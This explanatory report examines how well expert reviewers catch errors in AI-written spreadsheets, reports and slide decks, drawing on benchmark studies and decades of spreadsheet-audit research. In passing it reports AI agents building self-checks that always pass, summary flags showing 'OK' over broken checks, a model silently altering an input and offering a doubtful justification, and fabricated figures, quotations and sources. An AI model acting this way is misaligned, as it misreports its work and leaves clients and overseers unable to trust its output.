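# How reliably experts find hidden errors in long AI-written reports, spreadsheets and slide decks

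## What does an expert reviewer check, and how are missed errors counted?

Expert review is the usual way to judge professional work that has no single right answer, such as a company valuation, a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Someone with experience in the field reads the finished work, compares it with its source material and decides whether it is fit to use. AI systems now produce such work in full, often as a set of files. Researchers evaluate it by the same method, showing an expert the AI's work and a human professional's work and asking which is better.

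The deliverable is the finished work under review, which may be one document or several, such as a workbook, a report and a slide deck. Expert reviewers can check it against the reference files, which are the source material that came with the task. A reviewer with an hour or two for a long deliverable may well miss some of its errors. Missed errors can cost the client money. They can also distort the measurement, because reviewers can't mark a deliverable down for errors they didn't see.

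### How GDPval compares AI and human work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in September 2025, is a good example of such a comparison. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, including accountants, lawyers, pharmacists, mechanical engineers and film editors. Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. OpenAI made 220 of these public, and the published expert gradings cover only those.

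Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that a human professional produced in response. In one example, from a poster on *GDPval* for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a formatted guide to booking the club's guest houses, using one document that lists the steps and another that contains the screenshots. Other tasks take much more work. The *GDPval* paper's cost analysis gives an average of 404 minutes, or about seven hours, for a professional to complete a public task, but a table of task statistics in the same paper gives a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of five. The experts estimated these times, and colleagues from the same occupation checked the estimates.

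OpenAI recruited more experts from each occupation to grade the work. Each grader received the request, the reference files and two or more deliverables, ranked the deliverables and wrote a justification. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), graders did not know which work was human, and they rated the AI deliverable better than, as good as or worse than the human one. The win rate is the share of these pairwise comparisons that the AI deliverable wins, and the win-or-tie rate also counts ties. The best model's win-or-tie rate rose from 47.6% in the original paper to roughly 74% on the 2026 poster.

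The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left style and content unchanged, and some models had recognisable habits. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. To even out individual taste, the team took three deliverables per model for each task and had three graders assess each one. Two graders of the same deliverable agreed about 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of them calls a tie. This agreement is weak evidence that graders find errors, because two graders who overlook the same wrong total will also agree.

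Graders consider whether the deliverable follows the instructions and whether its content is correct, and often its structure, style, formatting and relevance as well. In their written justifications, they explain why one deliverable beat the other, but nobody asked them to list every mistake. A justification may therefore leave out an error for at least two reasons. The grader may have missed it, or may have seen it and thought it too small to matter, and a win rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

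### Time and files

The paper gives two figures for grading time. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The cost analysis uses an average of 109 minutes, which was measured with monitoring software and covers only the first time a grader worked on a given task. That first time presumably includes reading the request and the reference files, which would go faster when the same task came back with another model's work.

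Both figures are averages of the time graders took, not time limits, and some comparisons must have taken much longer than others. In each comparison, a grader has to read at least two deliverables as well as the reference files. If a grader split the time evenly between two deliverables and spent none on the reference files, an hour would allow 30 minutes for each deliverable, and 109 minutes would allow about 55. The cost analysis nevertheless uses 109 minutes as its estimate of the time needed to assess a single AI deliverable.

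GDPval tasks have a median of one reference file and one deliverable file, with means of 1.92 and 1.54 and maximums of 38 and 36. These figures come from a table on the public tasks, but the main text gives a maximum of 17 reference files for those tasks and 38 for the full set. A package with a workbook, a report and a deck therefore has more files than the typical GDPval deliverable but far fewer than the largest.

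Other studies have given reviewers less time. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, from architecture to data analysis, which had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. They gave evaluators at most 20 minutes to decide whether an AI deliverable was as acceptable as the human one, and at most 30 minutes to compare two AI deliverables. Evaluators took an average of 11.4 and 17.4 minutes, respectively. Three people judged each case and the majority decided. The team also audited every AI deliverable that evaluators had marked as successful, since that is where an overlooked error would matter. By contrast, OpenAI's second review in GDPval covered comparisons that its model GPT-5 had lost.

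Practising lawyers were quicker still in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They were encouraged to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation, and the median pairwise comparison took 1.92 minutes. They were judging AI-written answers to legal tasks, so the figure does not carry over to a multi-file financial package, but it does show that reviewers can stop long before using all the time they are given.

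### Detection rate, false alarms and escaped errors

None of these three studies reports the detection rate (*d*), which is the share of the errors in a deliverable that reviewers find. An escaped error is one that remains in the deliverable after the review. A false alarm is something correct that a reviewer marks as an error.

Suppose a researcher plants eight errors in a report and gives it to a reviewer. The reviewer flags seven passages, of which five contain planted errors and two are correct.

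| | Reviewer marked it | Reviewer did not mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 5 errors found | 3 escaped errors |
| Correct | 2 false alarms | the rest of the report |

The detection rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. The precision, meaning the share of the reviewer's marks that point to real errors, is 5/7, or about 71%. Both numbers are needed because either one is easy to raise alone. A reviewer who marks every line has a detection rate of 100%, but the marks don't help anyone find the errors. Reporting one obvious error and then stopping gives a precision of 100% and a detection rate of 12.5%.

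The same four-way sorting works for automated checkers. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, uses an AI judge. Human experts checked the judge's verdicts and recorded which mistakes it caught, which mistakes it missed, which correct work it wrongly flagged and which correct work it passed. The judge missed real mistakes at a much higher rate than it flagged correct work. A checker like this can seem more reliable than it is because it raises few false alarms.

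When a reviewer finds five errors in an ordinary deliverable, nobody knows whether it contained five or fifty, so the detection rate can't be calculated. The human deliverable in a pairwise comparison doesn't provide that total, because it is a second attempt at the task and may contain errors too. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses GDPval's expert deliverables to estimate how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, takes them as reference points "without assuming they are error-free".

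To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know the total number of errors. They can plant the errors themselves, so that they know the number in advance, or have someone audit the work much more fully afterwards and treat the audit's findings as the true total. An audit covers errors that arose naturally, but the auditor misses some too, so rates based on audits tend to be too high. For example, if the audit brings the total to eight when the deliverable really contains ten, a reviewer who found five appears to have caught 62.5% of the errors but actually caught 50%.

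A document may already contain errors before the researcher plants any. If one of the two false alarms above turns out to be the original author's mistake, precision rises to 6/7, while the detection rate for planted errors stays at 5/8. A careful experimenter therefore has to check every apparent false alarm before counting it.

Studies of overall quality have the same problem. Yang and colleagues point out that no independent standard exists for deciding which of two legal documents is better, so they instructed an AI model to write each document at an excellent, good or intermediate level. Lawyers preferred the document from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The higher-level documents were usually longer, and when the researchers reversed the lengths, they estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with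 length. Length may be part of quality in legal work, but a reader can judge it without checking any statements.

### The example: a company purchase

In one example, an investor is thinking of buying a payroll-services company and asks for a purchase package. The package has a workbook with 1,000 formula cells, a 40-page report with 60 sourced figures and a 20-slide deck for the investor's board. It looks professional and the three files agree with one another, but it contains three errors.

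One error is in the workbook, where a total leaves out a row. The formula adds the seven cost lines in rows 10 to 16 but misses an eighth, of $340,000 a year, which was added late in row 17, just above the total. Annual profit is therefore $340,000 too high, and if the investor pays eight times annual profit, the price is $2.72 million too high. To find the error, a reviewer has to click on the total and compare the range in its formula with the rows above, or add up the column again. Reading the report and the deck will not help, since both show only the resulting number.

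Excel can warn reviewers about this slip, in which rows inserted between a list and its total stay outside the sum. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls the slip common enough for Excel to have a specific warning. Microsoft says the check is on by default and flags formulas whose range omits adjacent cells. On the desktop, a small triangle appears in the corner of the cell. Microsoft's help pages explain that once a user tells Excel to ignore the warning, it does not appear in later checks unless someone resets it. Microsoft also says that Excel for the web does not offer these error-checking rules, so a reviewer who opens the workbook in a browser may get no hint.

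Page 12 of the report gives an invented figure of $4.2 billion for the company's market and credits it to an industry study that nobody ever published. The number is plausible and the citation has the usual form, so nothing on the page distinguishes it from the other 59 sourced figures. A reviewer has to look for the study, open it if it exists, find the number and check that it refers to the same market and year. In this case the search finds nothing, but that is inconclusive because real industry studies can also be hard to find or sit behind a paywall. The reviewer can say that the figure is unsupported, but needs to do more work to show that it was invented. Slide 4 of the deck repeats the $4.2 billion, but this doesn't confirm the figure because it was copied from the report.

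The remaining error is a tax rule applied to an asset it does not cover. The company bought an office building in March 2025 for $7.8 million, not counting the land. US tax law generally spreads the cost of such a building equally over 39 years, or $200,000 for each full year. The workbook instead deducts the whole $7.8 million in the first year. It uses a real rule, a permanent 100% first-year deduction for eligible property acquired after January 19, 2025, on which the US tax authority has issued guidance (IRS, 2026). The purchase date fits the rule and the arithmetic is correct, so recalculating the cell does not reveal the error.

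To catch this error, a reviewer has to find out from the asset list what the $7.8 million bought, then check which kinds of property the deduction covers. A general memory of the tax code may not be enough. *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Expands 100% Depreciation Expensing Opportunities*, from the accounting firm BDO, explains that the same law allows full first-year deductions for certain buildings used in manufacturing, production or refining. A reviewer who recalls that some buildings now qualify could easily accept the figure without checking what this building is used for.

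## What mistakes do AI-written spreadsheets, reports and decks contain?

The purchase package is made up, but researchers found errors similar to each of its three in AI work they examined in 2025 and 2026. The strongest evidence comes from tests with an answer key, because the error count doesn't depend on what a grader notices.

### Spreadsheets that look finished but give wrong answers

In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch. These tasks make up MBABench-2.0, the test whose AI judge appeared in the previous section. Finance experts wrote the tasks, which range from company valuations to loan schedules, and supplied a complete solution and a list of questions for each. The team estimated that the hardest task would take 33 hours for a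 modeller with at least three years' experience. They ran more than 20 agents, each combining an AI model with the software it uses to work on files.

The rubric has 129 criteria, and 105 to 126 of them apply to any one task. One criterion requires every final answer to be correct. Most of the others concern whether someone else could read, check and reuse the workbook, for example whether it states its units and keeps typed-in numbers out of its formulas. A workbook passes if all its answers are correct and it breaks at most eight other criteria. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra working in OpenAI's Codex tool, passed 16% of the tasks. The true rate may be lower, because the judge missed 11.1% of the violations that human experts found in a sample of 12 workbooks.

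Graded only on accuracy, the best agent got everything right in 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above and in 45% of the hard ones. A single wrong answer fails the workbook, and one task has 130 questions, so a failed workbook may still be mostly correct.

Poeltl and colleagues found that as tasks got harder, agents handed in "complete, tidy workbooks with more wrong answers". The workbooks still had working formulas, a separate place for assumptions, a cover page and rows of checks. A reviewer who takes good structure as a sign of careful calculation would be misled most on the hard tasks, where errors are most common.

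The built-in checks are also weaker than they look. On one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is always true of an average. In dozens of workbooks, the overall error flag could show "OK" even when some of the checks it summarized were broken. One flag counted only the cells that showed "FAIL", so it missed checks that returned an Excel error.

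The team also worked out why final answers were wrong:

| Main cause | Share of wrong workbooks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paid the full monthly salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgement | 28% | Repaid debt only from cash while a committed credit line stood unused |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Left every answer cell blank |
| Faulty building from clear instructions | 11% | Modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
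| No sense check | 2% | Let the share of customers using a product grow past 100% |

The mix of errors depends on the AI model. Among the 12 Claude and GPT agents, misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the wrong workbooks, and faults in building or delivering the workbook caused 13%. For the eight agents with other models, the figures were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer building and delivery errors, but no fewer errors of reading or judgement. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports a similar split in 800 research analyses by AI agents, where engineering faults made up 7.9% of the recorded failures. The rest concerned faithfulness to the evidence, scientific integrity and depth of reasoning.

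### Two mistakes in numbers

The task with 130 questions requires ten years of daily accounts for a company, followed by a valuation. Poeltl and colleagues use it to illustrate how simple steps go wrong.

Suppose a cost is $100 a day, or $36,500 a year. The correct figures are $3,100 for January and $2,800 for February. An agent that divides the yearly cost by 12 gets $3,041.67 for every month, which is $58.33 too low in January and $241.67 too high in February. The twelve months still add up to $36,500, so a reviewer who checks the yearly total will find nothing wrong.

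In the other example, a cost averages $100 a day over the whole week but occurs only on weekdays. Each weekday's cost must therefore be $140 to reach $700 a week. An agent that enters $100 for each weekday gets only $500 a week. Over a year with 261 weekdays, its total is $26,100, which is more than $10,000 too low. Here the yearly total does reveal the mistake, but a reviewer who compares the daily row with the assumptions will see $100 in both places and may move on.

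In their actual attempts, seven agents made an even plainer misreading. They gave the balance of the shareholders' paid-in capital, 933.6 million, when the question asked for the cash movement, 26.4 million. Both figures are in the model, so recalculating the cell would not reveal the error. Only one agent answered all 130 questions correctly.

The results are different for small spreadsheets. In *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, Grossman and Hsu (2026) gave Anthropic's Excel add-in five teaching problems, the largest with about 100 data values. They compared the results with solutions they trusted and found that the stronger Claude models had built correct spreadsheets for all five. In the largest, though, Claude had changed one of the input values, which altered the result in its sixth significant digit. The change was too small to affect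 a business decision, but a reader of the finished workbook would have no reason to suspect it.

### Correct lists with items missing

Models make many of their errors when reading a workbook rather than building one. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested this with 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each about one workbook or data file. The agent had up to an hour and replied in text. A reply passed only if it met every criterion on an expert's list, which in 39 tasks meant naming every item in a set and nothing else. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts, and the median across 20 model configurations was 19.3%. The professionals based their tasks on work where AI had already failed them, so these scores probably understate how well models handle ordinary requests.

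Garre and colleagues looked closely at four failures. In two of them, the AI listed only correct items but left some out. One reply listed six of the nine tenancies whose rent terms were about to change and omitted three that appeared on another tab. The other gave three of eight medical form codes. A reviewer who checked each listed item against the workbook would find no mistake in either reply, and would have to redo the search to find the missing items.

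In a third case, GPT-6 Astra recommended two products as ready and stated that the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification. Another tab listed who was handling it and showed that only one product was cleared. A claim that information is missing is tedious to check because the reviewer has to look everywhere the information might be.

### Invented figures and files that disagree

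When a package has several files, they can also contradict one another. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 investment-banking tasks that call for workbooks, slide decks and reports, with an average of 150 grading criteria per task. The best model, GPT-5.4, met 57% of the criteria for technical correctness and 66% of those for consistency between files, tabs and slides. Bankers who rated the AI deliverables found none of them ready to send without changes. Newer models would probably do better, but when a package includes a deck, the reviewer also has to check that the slides agree with the other files.

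Some of these contradictions are visible to anyone who reads all the pages. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), a study of banking presentations, had an AI judge refuse to send any deck with a contradiction between pages or a figure it couldn't verify from those pages. An invented figure that is the same in every file, like the $4.2 billion in the purchase package, passes the check for contradictions.

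Fabricated content seems to be common in AI research reports. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, had former consultants grade 210 AI responses to consulting tasks. An AI classifier sorted the consultants' written comments and found complaints of fabricated data in 81 responses and of calculation errors that carried through to later figures in 96. These counts are approximate, since a simpler keyword method often assigned different labels. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) classified failures in AI research reports and found that 18.95% were fabricated content and 2.26% were poor organisation.

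Citations can mislead even when the links work. In one response about delivery riders in India, Asthana and colleagues found links to a Chinese electronics datasheet and to programmers' questions about data files. The pages exist, so a reviewer who only checks that the links open would accept them.

### The reasons experts gave for rejecting AI work

In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the reasons graders gave for preferring the human deliverable. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently failed to provide promised files or ignored the reference data. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had formatting errors that the team considered egregious. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated, but accuracy was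 not the most common complaint about any of them.

Those reasons cover only the errors that graders noticed. Each deliverable also received at most one label, so a report that lost because of its layout could contain a wrong total that does not appear in the statistics. The contrast with MBABench-2.0, where good structure hid wrong answers, could mean that accuracy errors were less common in GDPval's tasks or that graders overlooked more of them. The models and tasks differ too much to tell which.

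The team asked other experts how serious GPT-5's failures were. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% of ratings they disagreed with the original grader and preferred the AI's work. This second review covered only deliverables that lost, so it could not catch a dangerous error in one that won.

BankerToolBench suggests that a single expert grader's list of complaints probably covers only some of a file's flaws. When Lau and colleagues asked bankers to criticise deliverables freely, different bankers pointed out very different flaws in the same files. But pairs of bankers agreed on 84.6% of verdicts when they were given a fixed list of criteria, so they could recognise the same faults once told where to look.

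### How the review standard changes the count

Even a complete search does not settle what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 consultations through three commercial AI medical scribes, which turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note, and obtained 565 notes. An AI model flagged 5,898 possible errors in the notes as important enough to examine. Two AI reviewers from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 of the errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of these.

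Some were serious. One note gave half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. Others described a physical examination during a telephone call.

The team then took 115 of the notes and changed only the stricter reviewer's instruction. The model flagged 27.8% of the notes under the original instruction, which was to reject a finding if there was any defensible reason to. The same model flagged 96.5% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The other company's model flagged 54.8% under the original instruction.

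Human judgement doesn't clearly favour either extreme. Two clinicians reviewed 13 findings that the panel had rejected and considered all of them genuine, which suggests that the strict count is too low. But they also accepted almost everything else they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree.

The detection rate depends on the standard for what counts as an error. On the 115 notes, the panel upheld 134 findings and the lenient reviewer upheld 1,023, including all of the panel's. Suppose a doctor had found 100 of the panel's 134 and nothing else. The doctor's detection rate would be about 75% by the panel's strict standard and 10% by the lenient one. The reviewers in this experiment were AI models, and human experts might differ less, but a detection rate still needs to be reported with a definition of an error.

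### What it takes to find each error

For a reviewer, the cause of an error matters less than the work needed to find it. The errors so far fall into four groups:

| What the reviewer has to do | In the purchase package | In AI work that researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Read the deliverable | None of the three errors | Blank answers, black squares in a PDF, a customer share above 100% |
| Recalculate or inspect formulas | The total that leaves out row 17 | 45 loan payments instead of 46 |
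| Open the request, a reference file or an outside source | The invented $4.2 billion market | A balance given in place of a cash movement, missing tenancies, links to unrelated pages |
| Know the rule or professional practice | The building deducted in one year | Debt repaid from cash while a credit line stood unused |

Some errors, such as the tax deduction, need two of these steps.

The causes of error in MBABench-2.0 roughly fit these groups. Delivery failures and missing sense checks caused 17% of the wrong workbooks, and a reader can see most of these by opening the file and letting it recalculate. Faulty building caused another 11%, which a reviewer has to find by recalculating or looking at the formulas. To catch the 44% caused by misreading, a reviewer has to go back to the request, and to catch the 28% caused by poor judgement, they need professional knowledge. These last two causes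 account for nearly all the wrong workbooks from the strongest models, so checking the arithmetic will find a smaller share of AI errors as models improve.

A proposed error also has to be confirmed. In the scribe study, the panel upheld 32.2% of the proposed errors in doses and measurements and 24.6% of the proposed fabrications, but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. Reviewers can check a dose against the transcript, but to confirm an omission they also have to agree that the missing fact belonged in the note.

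### Are AI errors harder to see than human ones?

None of these studies directly compared AI's mistakes with people's. Poeltl and colleagues decided against a human baseline because the result would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work first. People also misread instructions and apply the wrong rule, and their spreadsheets contain plenty of errors. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison in which raters found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of notes written by physicians.

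Some AI errors, such as a workbook with no answers in it, are more obvious than any a professional would normally send out. Others are harder to find because the usual warning signs are missing. A person who rushes a valuation may well leave untidy formulas or an unfinished tab, but the agents in MBABench-2.0 produced orderly workbooks whether or not the answers were right. Among the consulting responses, scores for data accuracy and presentation had a correlation of 0.45, the weakest of any pair of criteria, so good presentation was only limited evidence of good data.

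Asking the author to explain a questionable choice is also less useful when the author is an AI. When Grossman and Hsu asked Claude why it had changed the data value, it replied that the change made the calculation more stable. They doubted this only because one of them is an expert in that kind of calculation, and even then they couldn't prove it false. Another time, Claude supported an answer with a quotation it attributed to a technology news site. When challenged, it admitted that it had made up both the quotation and the source.

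This evidence suggests that AI makes a different mix of errors from the one a reviewer of human work would expect, and that a quick read is more likely to miss them. It is unknown whether experts who recalculate the figures and open the sources also find fewer AI errors than human ones. Fox and colleagues expect doctors to overlook a plausible invented detail, such as an exact date where the patient had said "yesterday", but they did not test what a doctor catches before signing.

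## How many errors do working spreadsheets contain?

People's spreadsheets also contain errors, so a grader who compares AI and human work can miss errors in both. Researchers have counted the human errors since the 1980s through field audits, in which an auditor checks workbooks that an organisation uses. Auditors usually report the share of workbooks with at least one error. Some also report the cell error rate, which is the share of formula cells that contain an original error, not counting cells that only pick up a wrong number from another cell.

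### The early audits

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii collected the early audits and concluded that people make errors in a few percent of all cells, so the question for a large spreadsheet is how many errors it has (Panko, 1998). The oldest audits found fewer errors than later ones. Davies and Ikin found major errors in four of 19 spreadsheets in 1987. Cragg and King, who spent an average of two hours on each spreadsheet, found errors in five of 20 in 1993.

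Panko thought that auditing methods had improved after 1995 and averaged only the seven most recent studies. Three researchers at Dartmouth's business school, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, list them as follows:

| Audit | Workbooks | Share with errors | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks, 1995 | 1 | 100% | 1.2% |
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | 91% | not reported |
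| KPMG, 1998 | 22 | 91% | not reported |
| Lukasik, 1998 | 2 | 100% | 2.2% |
| Butler, 2000 | 7 | 86% | 0.4% |
| Clermont, 2002 | 3 | 100% | 3.0% |
| Lawrence and Lee, 2004 | 30 | 100% | 6.9% |
| Weighted average | 88 | 94% | 5.2% |

Powell and colleagues doubted both averages. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most gave little or no information about how errors were defined or found. The 5.2% average also depends heavily on Lawrence and Lee, whose 30 project-finance models make up 70% of the workbooks with a known cell error rate. Their 6.9% is the share of unique formulas about which auditors raised an issue with the developer. The auditors reviewed first versions, which developers then revised six times on average. The weighted average for the other 13 workbooks is 1.3%.

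In *Spreadsheet quality assurance*, a 2023 review of 122 papers published up to June 2022, Poon, Lau and colleagues still report that about 94% of spreadsheets in use contain faults. They took the figure from two earlier papers and did no audits of their own.

### An audit of 50 workbooks

The Dartmouth team also ran its own audit, using a written procedure that other researchers could repeat. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes the results for 50 completed workbooks. The team collected workbooks from consulting firms, a bank, a college, a state agency and an energy company, and found others on the web. It did not choose them at random, but they ranged in size from 25 formulas to more than 63,000, with a median of 1,294.

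The auditors were business and engineering students or recent graduates, with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours' training in the procedure. They first ran two auditing programs. One drew a map of each sheet showing which cells held labels, numbers and formulas, and which formulas were copies, so a cell that broke the pattern stood out. The auditors checked suspicious cells on the maps and worked through the programs' automatic warnings. They then read every formula they had not yet reviewed, and finally changed some inputs to see how the results responded. They had no access to the people who built the workbooks.

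An audit took 3.25 hours on average, including time to record errors, and the longest took 15.3 hours. The auditors found errors in 47 of the 50 workbooks, which happens to match Panko's 94%. They recorded 483 separate errors affecting 4,855 of the 270,722 formula cells, a cell error rate of 1.79%. The median workbook with errors had seven.

The automatic warnings would have been a poor substitute for the full procedure. About 90% of the main program's warnings pointed to correct cells, and the program gave no warning for 64% of the wrong cells.

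### How a small error rate becomes a near-certain error

An error rate of 1% or 2% per cell can make at least one error likely, because a workbook has many cells. Suppose each formula cell has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* cells are right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 100 cells and a 1% error rate, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

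| Cell error rate | 25 cells | 100 cells | 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (Butler) | 10% | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1.8% (Powell and colleagues) | 36% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 5.2% (Panko's average) | 74% | over 99% | over 99.9% |

The workbook in the purchase package has 1,000 formula cells, so by this calculation it almost certainly contains at least one error, even at the lowest rate in the table. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, applies the same reasoning to chains of cells that lead to a final result, where an error in any cell can make the result wrong.

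Real cells aren't independent, because people copy formulas. If someone copies a wrong January formula across the year, all twelve months are wrong, and copies of a correct formula are usually correct. In the 50 workbooks, each separate error affected ten cells on average. Only 10% or 25% of the formulas in the median workbook were unique, depending on which program counted them.

Suppose the 1,000 cells in the purchase package consist of 100 different formulas, each used ten times, and each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong. Each wrong formula affects ten cells, so the expected number of wrong cells is still ten. But the chance of at least one error falls from over 99.9% to 63%, because the author had only 100 opportunities to make one.

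Copied formulas also make error rates hard to compare. The two programs gave medians of 105 and 193 unique formulas per workbook, so a workbook with seven errors would have errors in roughly 4% to 7% of its unique formulas. This estimate is crude because it combines separate medians, but it is well above the 1.79% that the team got by counting every cell.

### What counts as an error?

Much of the disagreement about error rates comes from differing definitions of an error. Panko and Halverson distinguished quantitative errors, which make a number in the workbook wrong now, from qualitative errors, which are risky practices that could make a number wrong later.

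One common risky practice is hard-coding, which means typing a number directly into a formula. A formula that multiplies salaries by 1.07 is correct as long as the pay rise is 7%, but when the rise changes, someone has to find every formula that contains 1.07. Some typed numbers are fine, however. Powell and colleagues point out that few users would object to the 1 in a formula that multiplies last year's sales by (1 + growth rate).

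Hard-coded numbers accounted for 2,111 of the 4,855 error cells in the 50 workbooks, and excluding them lowers the cell error rate from 1.8% to 1.0%. The definition of an error matters even more in Clermont's audit of three large workbooks, where only 241 of the 1,832 error cells contained quantitative errors. Counting only those lowers the rate from 3.0% to 0.4%.

A formula can also be wrong while its current result is right. Poon and colleagues use software engineers' terms, calling the wrong formula a fault and a wrong result a failure. In their example, a company pays 5% commission on sales of $1,500 or more and 3% on anything less. The formula tests for sales above $1,500, so it gives $45 instead of $75 for sales of exactly $1,500 and the correct amount for all others. A reviewer will almost certainly miss this fault by checking a few results, but might find it by reading the formula.

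### Which errors changed the numbers?

The Dartmouth team did a second audit to find out how much errors mattered (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*). It covered 25 workbooks from volunteers at two consulting firms, a financial services firm, a manufacturer and a college. Two researchers audited each workbook independently, pooled their findings and discussed every issue with the developer. They ignored most hard-coded numbers. When an issue proved to be an error, they corrected it and recorded the change in the most important number it affected.

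The auditors raised 381 issues. Of these, 117 turned out to be errors, and only 70 of the errors changed a number. Many of the other 47 were formulas that referred to the wrong cell, but the right cell happened to contain the same value. If a similar share of Lawrence and Lee's issues were real errors, their rate would fall from 6.9% to about 2%.

The team could calculate a percentage change for 66 of the errors. Of these, 47 changed the number by less than 10% and four by more than 100%. The largest dollar error was over $110 million. Some developers were not surprised by the findings. They said they knew a formula "wasn't quite right" but that its answer was correct or close enough, or that nobody used the result any more.

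The errors were also spread very unevenly across workbooks. Two workbooks from one organisation contained 66 of the 117 errors, while all five from a small consulting firm had none. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence (2008)* notes that this second result looks anomalous compared with every other study. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many errors any one workbook contains, even when its size is known.

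Other auditors set their own thresholds for reporting errors. Coopers & Lybrand reported an error only if it put a bottom-line figure off by at least 5%, and KPMG only if it would make a difference to decision makers, according to Panko's *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (2006). Two heads of British spreadsheet-auditing practices told Panko that about 5% of the workbooks they audited had errors that one of them called "show stoppers".

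| What the auditors counted | Workbooks audited | Share with such an error |
|---|---|---|
| Any of six error types, including hard-coded numbers (Powell and colleagues) | 50 | 94% |
| Errors confirmed with the developer (Powell and colleagues) | 25 | 64% |
| Confirmed errors that changed a number (same audit) | 25 | 44% |
| Bottom-line figure at least 5% off (Coopers & Lybrand) | 23 | 91% |
| More tax to pay (Butler, 1992) | 273 | 10.7% |
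| "Show stoppers" (Panko's interviews) | not reported | about 5% |

Definitions explain only some of these differences. Coopers & Lybrand used a stricter test than the Dartmouth team but still found errors in 91% of workbooks. It may have audited larger or riskier models, and Panko reports that the commercial audits took several days per workbook. The actuary Louise Pryor notes that selection could bias the rates in either direction, because organisations may submit their most carefully built workbooks or the ones they already suspect.

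### Errors the audits missed

*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software (2010)* suggests that Powell and colleagues' audit of 50 workbooks may have missed many errors, especially the human mistakes that auditing programs can't detect. The auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours per workbook, including the time to run the programs and write up the findings. Powell and colleagues wrote that the procedure wasn't guaranteed to find every error. The auditors couldn't ask the developers about suspicious formulas, so they sometimes accepted one because they couldn't be sure it was wrong.

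If the cells they marked were wrong, 1.8% is a lower bound on the error rate under their definition. If they found half of the error cells, roughly the share of planted errors that reviewers find in laboratory tests, the true rate would be 3.6%.

Auditors would have missed some errors even with more time. In their second audit, Powell and colleagues found that most workbooks did not document where their data came from, so they had no practical way to check it. They also could not tell from a workbook alone whether its author had misunderstood the problem. Auditors using similar methods could find the total that leaves out row 17 in the purchase package, but they would probably accept the $7.8 million deduction, because the formula does what its author intended. Audited error rates for human workbooks therefore leave out most misread instructions, which are the main cause of wrong answers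 in AI-built workbooks, so they are not a fair baseline for AI error rates.

### What escaped errors do

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG) keeps a public collection of spreadsheet failures. Thorne and Collins (2026) classified 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026 in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*. Formula and logic errors caused 35, data-entry errors 19, and mistakes in moving or sorting data 17. Together, these ordinary slips account for 71 incidents. Another 32 fall into categories that don't require a wrong number, such as hidden rows that exposed personal data.

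The collection can't provide an error rate, because it includes only failures that became public and were traced to a spreadsheet, and nobody knows how many other workbooks had similar errors that caused no scandal. It does show that organisations with plenty of expertise can miss simple errors. In 1995, an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left out a minus sign and turned a $1.3 billion loss into a gain, so the fund had to withdraw a dividend it had announced. In 2024, Norway's sovereign wealth fund reported losing about $92 million because of one wrong date.

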